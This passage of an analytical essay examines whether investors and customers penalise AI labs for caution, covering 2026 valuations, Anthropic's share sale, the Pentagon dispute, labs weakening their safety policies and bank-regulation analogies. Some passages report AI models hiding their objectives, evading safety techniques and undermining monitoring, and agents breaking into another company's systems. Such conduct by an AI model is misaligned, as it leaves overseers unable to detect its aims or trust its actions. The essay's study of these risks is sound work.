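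Vlastelica (2026), in *Wall Street's favorite bet comes undone as chips whipsaw market*, reports that the index rose or fell by at least 4% on nearly half of July's trading days. If daily returns roughly followed a bell curve, their standard deviation was almost 6%, and a fall as large as the one on 14 September would happen about one day in six. If the standard deviation had halved by September, such a fall would happen about one day in forty. The size of the fall is therefore fairly weak evidence that anything unusual happened.

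The same is true of individual companies. SK Hynix shares fell 9.61% in one day in July after the company announced a record quarterly profit, according to Semafor's *Chip firms lead tech stocks rout despite blockbuster earnings* (2026). That fall was bigger than the one after Amodei's essay.

Borrowing can make such falls larger, because when lenders force some owners to sell, a share can fall further than the news alone would justify. Vlastelica describes how Situational Awareness, a hedge fund that had bet heavily on AI, had to sell billions of dollars of shares in July to satisfy its lenders.

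### Who gained from the news

The pattern of gains and losses is better evidence of the cause of the fall than its size. Higher oil prices and interest rates should hurt most companies, yet more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell. Chipmakers lost value while several of their largest customers gained. Software companies whose shares had fallen on fears of AI competition, including Adobe, Autodesk and Intuit, rose by 5% or more. Interest rates cannot easily explain this pattern, but it is roughly what one would expect if investors thought AI would now develop more slowly.

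Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, told Roytburg that companies that buy chips might benefit if AI progress slows. Microsoft, Amazon and Google must keep building data centres while AI improves quickly, but in a slowdown they could stop building and collect the income from what they already own. A hypothetical company that earns $150 billion a year before investment and spends $120 billion of it on data centres has $30 billion left. If it halved that spending and its earnings stayed the same, it would have $90 billion left, and its chip suppliers would lose up to $60 billion of sales.

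Dan Ives, another analyst, saw a different opportunity. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could catch up. This would be selection against caution, since business would move to labs that had not slowed. Meta's gain that morning is consistent with either argument.

Other prices fit Luria's argument better. Chipmakers' shares fell, but total demand for chips should have held up if investors had expected less cautious labs to take over the work. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI and should have suffered if OpenAI was about to lose its lead, but its shares rose. Alphabet's shares also rose, even though it owns a frontier lab that an industry-wide slowdown would restrain. The gains seem to have lasted through the day, because the S&P 500 sector that contains Alphabet and Meta closed 2.8% higher.

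This evidence suggests that shareholders in chip suppliers, and in companies such as SoftBank that need a lab's value to keep rising, have the most to lose from a slowdown across all labs. Shareholders in a lab with a wealthy parent company may even welcome one. This supports the earlier suggestion that Nvidia could tolerate one cautious lab and still oppose a rule that slowed all of them.

Investors would probably react more strongly to a real slowdown. Luria doubted that the labs were slowing at all, because none had announced a halt to training. President Trump rejected controls on AI that day, which made a binding rule less likely. Amodei's views were also not entirely new. He had already complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions respond far too slowly to AI, and more than a thousand AI employees had petitioned for a slowdown in July. The larger surprise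 was probably that his main rivals agreed with him.

### Anthropic's restricted model

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known case of a lab voluntarily withholding a model. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 but gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers did. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) describes how the company extended the programme in June to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release them without similar safeguards.

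Investors kept raising their estimate of what the company was worth.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| February | Raised $30 billion privately | $380 billion |
| April | Announced Mythos and restricted access | No new price |
| May | Raised $65 billion privately | $965 billion |
| 18 November | Sold shares to the public at $83 | About $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November | Shares closed at $97.17 | About $1.75 trillion |

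The May figure includes the $65 billion of new money, so investors valued the company at $900 billion before that investment, up from $380 billion in February. This is strong evidence against the idea that funders abandon any lab that withholds a product, but much weaker evidence against smaller penalties. If the restriction had cut Anthropic's value by 10%, the May valuation would have been about $1.07 trillion without it, and nobody could have detected the difference in a company whose value had more than doubled in three months.

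Revenue growth could explain the whole increase in Anthropic's valuation, which grew fourfold while sales grew almost fivefold. In February, sales were running at about $14 billion a year, and investors paid roughly $27 for each dollar of annual sales. By the third quarter, sales were running at about $67 billion a year, and investors paid about $22 per dollar at the November offer price. Investors often pay less per dollar of sales as a company gets larger and its growth is likely to slow. The fall might also include a penalty for caution, or a reward for caution might have prevented a bigger fall.

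Investors may also have been responding to the quality of the model. Anthropic had announced that its new model was too good at finding security flaws to sell freely, which was good publicity for a company that sells coding tools. Even an investor who cared nothing about safety could have taken the announcement as a sign that Anthropic was ahead. Withholding a model because it was unreliable would have suggested the opposite, and the lab might have found it much harder to raise money.

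The restriction also hurt Anthropic less than a full pause would have. The company kept selling its other models, and the organisations with access to Mythos included potential large customers. If its rivals were 6 to 12 months behind, it could wait for some of that time without losing its lead. Strong sales may also have helped Anthropic afford the restriction, so we cannot infer that caution helped the company raise money.

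By late June the US government had also placed export restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model because of security worries, according to Gavin and Nguyen. It had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages, starting with approved partners. Matt Bryson, an analyst at the investment firm Wedbush, thought uncertainty about such releases might have contributed to that week's fall in technology shares, because delayed models could reduce demand for the computing power that runs them. But neither restriction was the lab's own choice, and the report about OpenAI's listing came out on the same day as the GPT-5.6 news.

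OpenAI cut its funding target three months after it paused training, which seems to point in the opposite direction from Anthropic's experience. But an accident caused the pause, so investors may have been reacting to the accident rather than to the caution. The comparison can't isolate the effect of caution because it covers only two labs, with very different kinds of restraint and very different accounts.

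### What the share sale measured

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had confidentially filed for a public share sale, which gave investors more than five months to consider its unusual commitments. Axios wrote that the company's dispute with the Pentagon could make investors warier of its public benefit status. PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, also treated governance as a possible weakness. It gave Anthropic a provisional governance score of 8.0 and expected the prospectus to move it to between 5.5 and 8.5, a fall of up to 2.5 points or a rise of up to 0.5.

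Anthropic's bankers proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, and the company sold at $83, 6% above the top of that range. The company sold about 956 million shares, and existing owners sold about 24 million, or 2.4% of the total (Anthropic, 2026). The shares rose 17% on the first day. Anthropic would have raised about $13.6 billion more at that day's closing price, so it clearly had no shortage of willing buyers.

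A price above the range does not rule out a discount for caution, because the bankers set the range after talking to investors and would already have included any discount. First-day gains are also common in public offerings, partly because companies and their bankers tend to set the price low enough to be sure of selling all the shares.

The sale also covered only about 5% of the company, so the price depended on the investors who were keenest to own it, and those who disliked the public benefit status could stay away. Even if the average investor valued a cautious lab at 20% less than a similar lab without such commitments, the lab could still sell 5% of its shares at full price to people who did not mind them. This is reassuring for a lab that needs only a limited amount of money, but less so for one that must repeatedly raise very large sums, because it will eventually run out of its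 most sympathetic buyers.

No other company is an obvious comparison for the price. OpenAI is also a public benefit corporation, so legal form does not distinguish the two labs. Alphabet and Meta have huge advertising businesses, and most of their value is unrelated to how they develop AI.

The September essay does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much. Excluding the money raised in the sale, the company was worth about 47% more at the November offer price than in May. Investors had learned in the meantime that its chief executive, Amodei, wanted the industry to slow down. But the slowdown he asked for would also cover his rivals, which would leave Anthropic's lead largely intact.

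### What Anthropic told its shareholders

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's prospectus describe threats to its business. Nolan reports that these include the existential risk mentioned earlier and several risks to the quality of the company's safety work. Its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a model with bad aims could undermine the work meant to detect those aims. The models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. The company expects that it may become less able to measure whether they behave as intended.

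It also warned that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the harm from a catastrophic AI accident. Shareholders should care about this even if they ignore the harm to outsiders, because an uninsured claim could ruin the company. But outsiders could still bear most of the harm. If an accident did $5 trillion of damage and bankrupted a lab worth $1.5 trillion, outsiders would bear $3.5 trillion of the damage even if they received the lab's whole value.

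Investors paid more than the expected price for the shares despite these warnings. They may have read the warnings and thought the danger was small or would fall mostly on other people. Many probably gave them little weight. American companies list every serious risk they can think of because shareholders can sue if an important one is left out. Investors therefore learn less from a frightening list than they would if the company had no legal reason to publish it.

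The sale is also a poor test of how investors would treat a lab that held back at real cost, because Anthropic had told them in the prospectus, as Mowshowitz reads it, that it would not slow down on its own. In February, before the May round, Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Buyers in November therefore had little reason to pay less on account of a future pause.

SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* goes a little too far in suggesting that the listing would probably force a choice between the public benefit structure and obligations to shareholders. Anthropic's directors have a legal duty to weigh both, and unhappy shareholders cannot remove them because the founders hold voting control. But shareholders can still sell, and a lower share price would make acquisitions, pay and new funding more expensive. That pressure will be much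 easier to observe now that the shares trade every day.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic's most visible punishment came from a customer, the US Department of War. In February 2026, after the company refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, President Trump directed every federal agency to stop using its technology. The department also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts military contractors as well as the department itself.

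The direct loss was small, because Anthropic's contract with the department was worth at most $200 million, about 0.3% of a year's sales at the third-quarter rate. The label could do more damage. Anthropic warned in its prospectus, Nolan reports, that the dispute might cause "significant reputational harm" however the court cases ended. Customers might delay purchases, go elsewhere or demand extra protection in their contracts. If the dispute drove away customers who account for even 5% of its sales, the company would lose about $3.4 billion a year, 17 times the contract's maximum value.

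The courts have disagreed about whether the government acted lawfully. In August a federal district court largely sided with Anthropic and found that the government had violated its right to free speech by retaliating against it. In September a divided panel of the appeals court in Washington upheld the supply-chain designation. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, so the designation was still in dispute when the company sold its shares.

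This looks more like selection against caution than anything that happened in the stock market. The department left Anthropic because of the company's principles, and a competitor, OpenAI, took the work within a day. But OpenAI said that its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. If so, the department may have objected less to the limits themselves than to Anthropic's insistence on enforcing them, or to the company's politics. The district court's finding of retaliation supports that interpretation, although the appeals court's ruling makes it less certain.

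The government also had powers that ordinary customers lack. A bank that dislikes a lab's terms can buy from someone else, but it can't order other companies to do the same. The government's penalty therefore shows that safety principles can be expensive, but not that markets punish them. Some consumers instead rewarded Anthropic, whose Claude app rose to the top of Apple's US list of free apps at the end of February, while the dispute was in the news.

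Investors also kept backing the company. The May round closed about three months after the designation, and the November sale followed the defeat in the appeals court. Investors may have thought the lost business was trivial compared with Anthropic's growth. They may also have noticed that the company had refused particular uses of its models without slowing their development, so its competitive position was unharmed.

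### OpenAI's conditional funding

Funders can influence a lab without leaving it by writing conditions into their investments. OpenAI is the clearest public example. It began as a non-profit in 2015, and in 2019 it created a subsidiary to raise money, with a limit on how much investors could earn. By 2024 investors wanted ordinary shares with no limit. Investors in its $6.6 billion round that October gained the right to ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years.

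In March 2025, SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI on stricter terms. The total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, when its business became a public benefit corporation, and SoftBank later provided the rest of its money.

Up to $20 billion of OpenAI's funding therefore depended on a change in its legal structure, and OpenAI made the change in time. This is good evidence of an incentive, because the condition could influence OpenAI without SoftBank withdrawing any money. It also shows that completed funding rounds can be misleading, because they suggest investor confidence while the conditions attached to them may never become public.

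Investors wanted a larger share of the profits and stock they could eventually sell, but the terms did not require OpenAI to release models faster or spend less on safety. OpenAI had also planned to end the non-profit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. SoftBank still invested in full, so it apparently cared more about returns than about who appointed the board.

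Removing a limit on profits may still affect how much risk funders want. Suppose a safe plan would multiply an investor's money by 8, while a risky one has a 20% chance of multiplying it by 50 and otherwise loses everything. If the investor can keep at most 20 times the original investment, the risky plan returns only 4 times the investment on average, so the safe plan is better. Without the limit, the risky plan returns 10 times on average, and an investor who cares about the average will prefer it. OpenAI's limits were high enough that they might rarely have mattered, but removing them could only have made very large, risky gains more attractive.

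### Money for a lab with no product

Safe Superintelligence appears to be the best evidence that some investors will wait for a product. Ilya Sutskever started the company with two colleagues in June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI. They planned to sell nothing before building a safe superintelligence, so that short-term commercial pressure would not affect the work. Without offering a product, the company raised $1 billion in September 2024 and about $2 billion more in April 2025, at a valuation of $32 billion.

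Its investors accepted a long wait for revenue, but they were not paying the company to go slowly. A lab that sells nothing can put nearly all its computing power into research, and investors may have hoped this would let the company reach superintelligence before labs that also had to serve customers. The company also had no existing sales, so its investors never had to accept losing customers to a rival.

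Sutskever's reputation may matter more to investors than his plan. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati, raised $2 billion in 2025 at a valuation of $12 billion before it had released a product. It had made no similar promise to stay out of the market until its technology was safe. Investors were evidently willing to back famous researchers with or without that promise.

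Sutskever also softened the promise in November 2025, when he said that the company might release something earlier after all, partly because people would benefit from seeing powerful AI before it arrived in its final form. That is a reasonable safety argument, but an earlier release would also suit a company that may need more money. The $3 billion it raised is less than a twentieth of what Anthropic raised in May 2026, so investors willing to give this much to a lab that holds back might not give one the amounts that frontier labs raise.

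### What so few cases can identify

Anthropic's funding rounds rule out the simplest version of the strong thesis, that any visible restraint cuts a lab off from capital, but they are consistent with a substantial penalty. A 10% discount on a company worth $1.5 trillion would be $150 billion, more than Anthropic had ever raised in private funding. Fast growth and excitement about a new model could easily hide a discount of that size.

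A better test would be a case where a lab gave up a lot of revenue while its rivals carried on, with no accident or technical breakthrough in the same month. Anthropic's daily share price now makes such a test possible, but one case might not be enough. If the shares' unexplained daily moves had a standard deviation of 4%, the shares would have to fall by about 8% for the effect of a single announcement to be clear. Detecting an average fall of 2% would take about 16 separate announcements, and the industry has produced only a few.

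Funding contracts could provide an answer sooner. A clause that let investors withhold money or demand repayment after a voluntary pause would be direct evidence of a penalty, even if no lab ever paused. Terms protecting a lab's right to delay a model would be equally good evidence that investors would accept caution. Labs and their investors publish few of these clauses.

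## How labs changed their own safety commitments under competition

A penalty for caution shows up in a funding round only if the lab stays cautious long enough for investors to impose it. Before 2008, established mortgage lenders loosened their standards when new competitors arrived, even though the newcomers took few of their customers. An AI lab can likewise loosen its safety rules while its funding, staff and valuation all keep growing.

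The wording of a lab's safety commitments is better evidence of whether the lab is still cautious than its valuation is. Suppose investors see a 40% chance that a lab's safety policy will one day require a pause, and expect a pause to cut the lab's value by 30%. If they are sure the lab will follow the policy, they should pay 12% less for the lab. If they see only a 10% chance that the lab will follow it, they should pay 1.2% less, a discount too small to notice.

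### Telling pressure from a change of mind

A lab can have good reasons to weaken a safety commitment, such as learning that a danger is smaller than it feared or finding a cheaper safeguard. It should then be able to point to new evidence, and it would make the same change even if every rival kept the stricter rule. Some of its other revisions should make the policy stricter, because new evidence won't always be reassuring. A lab under competitive pressure is more likely to loosen a rule shortly before following it would hurt its business, and to mention rivals when it explains the change.

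A lab may also loosen a commitment because it decides that holding back alone does nothing to reduce the danger, even though it thinks the danger is as large as ever. Competition causes this change too, but the motive need not be profit. If the lab is sincere, it should keep the strict rule wherever rivals could not take advantage of its restraint.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required safeguards to match a model's level of dangerous capability, such as real help with making biological weapons. Anthropic said at the time that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safeguards fell behind. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming a British government proposal, described the company's "commitment to pause the scaling" as perhaps the policy's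 most notable feature. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, still contained a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 24 February, separates what the company plans to do regardless of other labs from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The most demanding standards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

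Anthropic could always amend its earlier policy, and an exception let it relax its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without comparable safeguards. But to use the exception, Anthropic would have had to publicly acknowledge the overall danger. The rewritten policy made something close to that exception the normal rule.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Second, governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, considers protection against the most capable state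 hackers "currently not possible".

The company was more direct about competition when it spoke to journalists. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Competition seems to have been the decisive reason Anthropic dropped the pause. None of the reasons above is that AI turned out to be less dangerous. Ambiguous thresholds are a good reason to write better ones, but they don't explain dropping the pause, since Anthropic added the safeguards anyway when it was unsure in May 2025 whether a model had crossed a threshold. One company's inability to provide a safeguard doesn't explain it either, because the old policy would have required a pause in exactly that case. That inability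 is a reason to continue only if rivals would carry on.

Anthropic also made the change before any rival had exploited a pause. Its policy describes a world in which careful labs stop and careless ones set the pace of development, but says "this situation has not yet arisen". No funder or customer had punished the company for pausing under its policy, so the change reflects incentive rather than selection.

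### What Anthropic still promises

Some commitments in Anthropic's new policy depend on what competitors do. These apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which the company defines by how much they could speed up AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it thinks the lead is significant |
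| Every close competitor has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor lacks strong safeguards | No specific promise to delay |

Anthropic's promise to delay when it leads supports the view that it is sincere about strategy, since a company that cared only about revenue would have no reason to make that promise. But the situation in the last row is probably the most likely. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of showing that their safeguards were strong, all four would do so only 41% of the time. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it leads.

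In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it could pause in other circumstances too. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the commitments do not cover, but does not commit it to pausing in those cases.

The motives for smaller revisions are harder to judge. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated employees. It argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, and that very few employees could steal a model. This argument is about risk, not competition. But Anthropic activated the standard that same month, so the timing would also fit a company that could not meet the original version.

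In July 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. The new wording requires the overall pace of progress to rise. If progress would have halved without AI tools, and the tools kept it at its old pace, they would not cross the threshold even though they doubled the rate of progress. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might simply continue, which is plausible. But the revision narrows a commitment while AI is doing a growing share of the company's research.

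Not every change loosened the policy. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, originally allowed the company to release a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was medium or lower. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions, and even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

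The change to the rule for "high risk" models is smaller than it sounds. The old limit applied to the risk left after safeguards, while the new "High" label describes what a model can do. A High model with strong safeguards might therefore have passed under either version.

The clause about rivals more clearly loosens OpenAI's commitments. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk of severe harm will not rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

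This clause responds directly to competition, since it has no effect until a rival acts. Whether it is reasonable depends on the type of danger. If a rival's model will help anyone build a weapon, an attacker can use that model, so a stricter filter at OpenAI prevents little harm. The argument is much weaker for accidents in which a lab loses control of its own model. If three labs each have an independent 5% chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one is 14.3%. Removing the risk at one lab lowers this to 9.8%, a fall of about 4.5 percentage points, compared with 5 points if the other labs posed no risk.

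The requirement to stay ahead of the rival also sets only a weak minimum. If the rival's filter stops half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the requirement with a filter that stops 55%. OpenAI would still have to judge that the change did not raise overall risk, but it makes that judgment itself.

In August 2026 OpenAI acted more cautiously than the clause might suggest. On the 7th, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. At that level, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet new security rules.

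Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in one kind of training for models the company planned to release. OpenAI had also put its largest planned run of that kind on hold. Its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Neither announcement cited a rival's behaviour to justify weaker safeguards.

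OpenAI's precautions are good evidence that a lab can tighten its practices in the middle of a race. They are weaker evidence of restraint for the sake of outsiders, because OpenAI's agents had just broken into another company's systems, and a firm that cared only about its own revenue might have done much the same. OpenAI described them as part of a broader tightening, not simply a reaction to the breach (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026).

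The delay to Astra was also short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached the Critical level, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced its broad release two days later, 27 days after the first warning. Development had moved faster than OpenAI's rules. In its 2025 framework, the company had expected to update them before any model became Critical, but it was still rewriting them on 18 August.

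### Google DeepMind's framework

Before Anthropic's rewrite, Google DeepMind said in its February 2025 framework that whether it adopted the recommended measures might depend on whether other organisations did the same. It updated the framework in September 2025 and again on 17 April 2026.

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* describes "a set of protocols that aims to address severe risks". It adds "tracked capability levels" to the critical levels the framework already used (Google DeepMind, 2025). The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* treats the new levels and a stronger security standard as improvements, but criticises the thin section on governance and the limited accountability to outsiders.

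ConductAtlas, a site that summarises company policies, reports that an internal body at Google DeepMind must approve a written safety case before any broad release. It also reports that the company still expects the full benefit of its security measures only if the rest of the industry adopts them.

Competition has therefore not pushed every revision towards weaker rules. But Google DeepMind decides for itself whether a model has reached a given level and whether the safeguards are good enough, so the stricter wording may not constrain it much. The text alone doesn't show whether the company would delay a profitable model.

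### Less time for testing

The most direct evidence of shorter testing concerns OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI's safety testers had about a week to examine GPT-4o, released that May, and that the company planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its staff. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that staff and outside testers now had days for work that once took months. One person who tested GPT-4 before its release in 2023 was given six months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient.

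Both reports relied largely on unnamed people, some of whom may have had grievances, but they describe a similar pattern. OpenAI's 2025 framework is consistent with that pattern. Under the framework, automated tests are the standard check, and an internal safety group decides whether a model also needs slower work such as expert testing or laboratory studies. The framework calls for independent tests of dangerous capabilities only in some cases, and only "when available and feasible".

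Calendar time is an imperfect measure of testing, since a computer can run thousands of tests overnight, but some important questions still take a long time to answer. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to learn whether its models gave real help with biology, and found that stronger models are available by the time such studies finish. Faster development can therefore make a test less useful even if the lab spends as much time on it as before.

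In October 2024, Anthropic extended its promised maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality work. It also admitted that it had finished one round three days late. The change looks more like a lesson about testing than a response to rivals, particularly because a fourfold increase in effective computing power, which also counts improvements in methods, would still require a new assessment. In the same review, Anthropic disclosed that some of its earlier tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

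### More outside review

Testing time has shrunk in some cases, but labs have promised outsiders more access. In August 2026 OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. Anthropic's February 2026 policy requires it to publish a risk report every three to six months. If a report covers highly capable models and the public version leaves out important information, Anthropic must show an outside reviewer a nearly complete version. The reviewer may publish criticism of the company, as long as the criticism does not reveal confidential information.

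In October 2026, METR, the non-profit that had studied Anthropic's pace of development, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect the risk if it were higher. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

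Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) summarises a Guardian report that Amodei had committed Anthropic to having outside evaluators work inside the company. These evaluators could discover problems earlier than reviewers who read a finished report. Unless they can delay a model, their influence will depend on whether managers, funders or the public act on what they find.

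### Whether promises should depend on rivals

The argument for conditional promises is that a pause by a careful lab can leave the world in more danger. Suppose a careful lab and a careless one are equally likely to build a very powerful AI first. The careful lab's AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and the careless lab's has a 30% chance, so the overall risk is 20%. If the careful lab pauses, it halves its risk to 5%, but its chance of finishing first falls to 10%. The overall risk then rises to 27.5%. The pause would lower the overall risk only if it also led the careless lab to reduce its risk below about 22%.

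The same reasoning can justify a very dangerous pace. When the careful lab's own AI has a 26% chance of causing a disaster, the overall risk is 28.0% if the lab races and 28.3% if it pauses to halve its own risk. By this reasoning, it should still race. Every lab can also believe that it is the careful one. In Gan's race model, where all the labs are equally careful, a lab that slows down alone reduces the danger. This defence of racing therefore depends on how much safer the lab really is than its rivals, which outsiders can rarely measure.

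One lab's weaker promises may also spread to regulation and to other labs. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require labs to publish safety frameworks, and GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the labs' voluntary policies as a foundation for those rules. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and asks why any other lab should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. But a promise that a lab will abandon when it becomes expensive gives false reassurance, and regulators are better off knowing that they can't rely on it.

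Some critics treat all the labs' safety commitments as worthless. Mowshowitz says many people now expect Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, as its critics say. But OpenAI had adopted its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic rewrote its policy, and Google DeepMind had made its measures conditional even earlier. Anthropic may deserve more criticism for abandoning a stronger promise, but that does not show it is less safe than the other two labs.

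Anthropic's position, set out in its February policy, is that careful labs that stop alone let careless ones set the pace. Huamani reports, however, that on 19 November Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026), he also said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. This sounds like the unilateral commitment that Anthropic had dropped nine months earlier, but the specific promises to delay in its written policy still depend on competitors.

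Amodei compared the speed-up from AI to that of a driver who used to go at 60 miles an hour and could now go at 200, and said that Anthropic might choose 90, or 1.5 times the old speed. The non-profit Model Evaluation and Threat Research put the company's actual pace at about twice that of a year earlier. The two figures may not measure the same thing, and Anthropic could still be moving much more slowly than it is able to. To check, outsiders would need to know which projects it had delayed, for how long, and what its rivals released in the meantime.

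## Rules that bound every bank at once, and their AI counterparts

When Wells Fargo refused to offer option mortgages, it lost business to rivals that sold them. If a regulator had banned the product, Wells Fargo would have lost only the borrowers who would accept no other kind of mortgage, because no rival could have supplied one. Selection against cautious banks comes from the business they lose to less cautious competitors. A common rule removes that loss, although every bank still gives up some sales.

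Governments have imposed rules on all banks at once for decades, so there is good evidence on what these rules achieve and how banks get round them. Many are macroprudential rules, which are meant to protect the whole financial system rather than any single bank.

### What the rules change in a bank's choices

A bank's capital is the money its owners have put in, plus the profits they have left there. It absorbs losses before depositors or lenders lose anything. A capital requirement sets a minimum ratio of capital to loans, so a bank can lend more only by putting more of its owners' money at risk.

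Suppose a bank has $100 billion of loans and $10 billion of capital, and keeps this year's profit of $1 billion. If capital must equal at least 8% of loans, its $11 billion of capital can support $137.5 billion of loans, so lending can grow by up to 37.5%. If the regulator raises the requirement to 10.5%, the same capital supports only $104.8 billion, and lending can grow by at most 4.8%. To grow by 37.5% under the higher requirement, the bank would need another $3.4 billion from its shareholders.

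A rival with the same capital faces the same limit, so it cannot take the customers this bank turns away. But a bank of the same size that had cautiously built up $14 billion of capital could still grow by a third while others can't, even though its spare capital won it no customers before the change.

The 2.5 percentage point increase in this example is the usual maximum for a countercyclical buffer, which national regulators can add when credit is growing fast and remove in a downturn. A bank that built up such a buffer alone would earn less than its rivals during the boom, when investors were comparing their results.

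A loan-to-value limit caps each mortgage at a share of the home's value. If the cap is 80%, the buyer of a $300,000 house needs a deposit of $60,000, and no bank can win the customer by accepting $15,000. Ireland's central bank introduced loan-to-value limits in 2015, along with limits on loans relative to income. Acharya, Bergant and colleagues (2022) found that banks then moved mortgage lending from poorer to richer borrowers and from cities to the countryside, and that house prices rose more slowly in the hottest markets. The banks most affected by the limits also took more risk in company loans and securities, which the limits didn't cover.

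Stress tests deal with losses too rare to show in a bank's recent results. The regulator describes a severe recession, and each bank must show that it would still have enough capital afterwards. Lehman's analysts gave their housing "meltdown" a probability of only 5%, which made it easy to discount. In a stress test, a bank must have enough capital for the scenario however unlikely its managers think it is. After the first large American test, in 2009, regulators told ten of the 19 biggest banks to add about $75 billion of capital in total. But every bank prepares for the same scenario, and the test offers little protection against a danger the regulator has not thought of.

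### Spain's buffers in a boom and a bust

Spain tried something close to a countercyclical buffer before most other countries. From 2000, its banks had to set aside money in good years for losses that had not yet appeared. The formula used past losses on each type of loan, so the rule cost some banks more than others, depending on which loans they already held.

Jiménez, Ongena, Peydró and Saurina (2017) used these differences to measure the effect. They compared loans that different banks made to the same firm, so a change in the firm's prospects could not explain the results. When the rule took effect, the most affected banks reduced their lending. But their customers borrowed from less affected banks instead, and the total credit available to firms hardly changed.

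The buffers were much more useful in the crisis. Banks that entered it with an extra percentage point of buffer increased their credit to firms by about 9 percentage points relative to other banks. The firms that borrowed from them had employment about 6 points higher and were about 1 point more likely to survive. Firms could not easily switch by then, because nearly all banks were cutting back.

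So the Spanish rule did more to protect firms in the bust than to restrain the boom. The buffers were also too small for the losses that followed, and in 2012 Spain had to borrow about €41 billion from other euro countries to rescue its banks. The boom years are the more worrying precedent for AI, because a rule that covers every firm can still move business to the firms it affects least.

### Lending that moved out of reach

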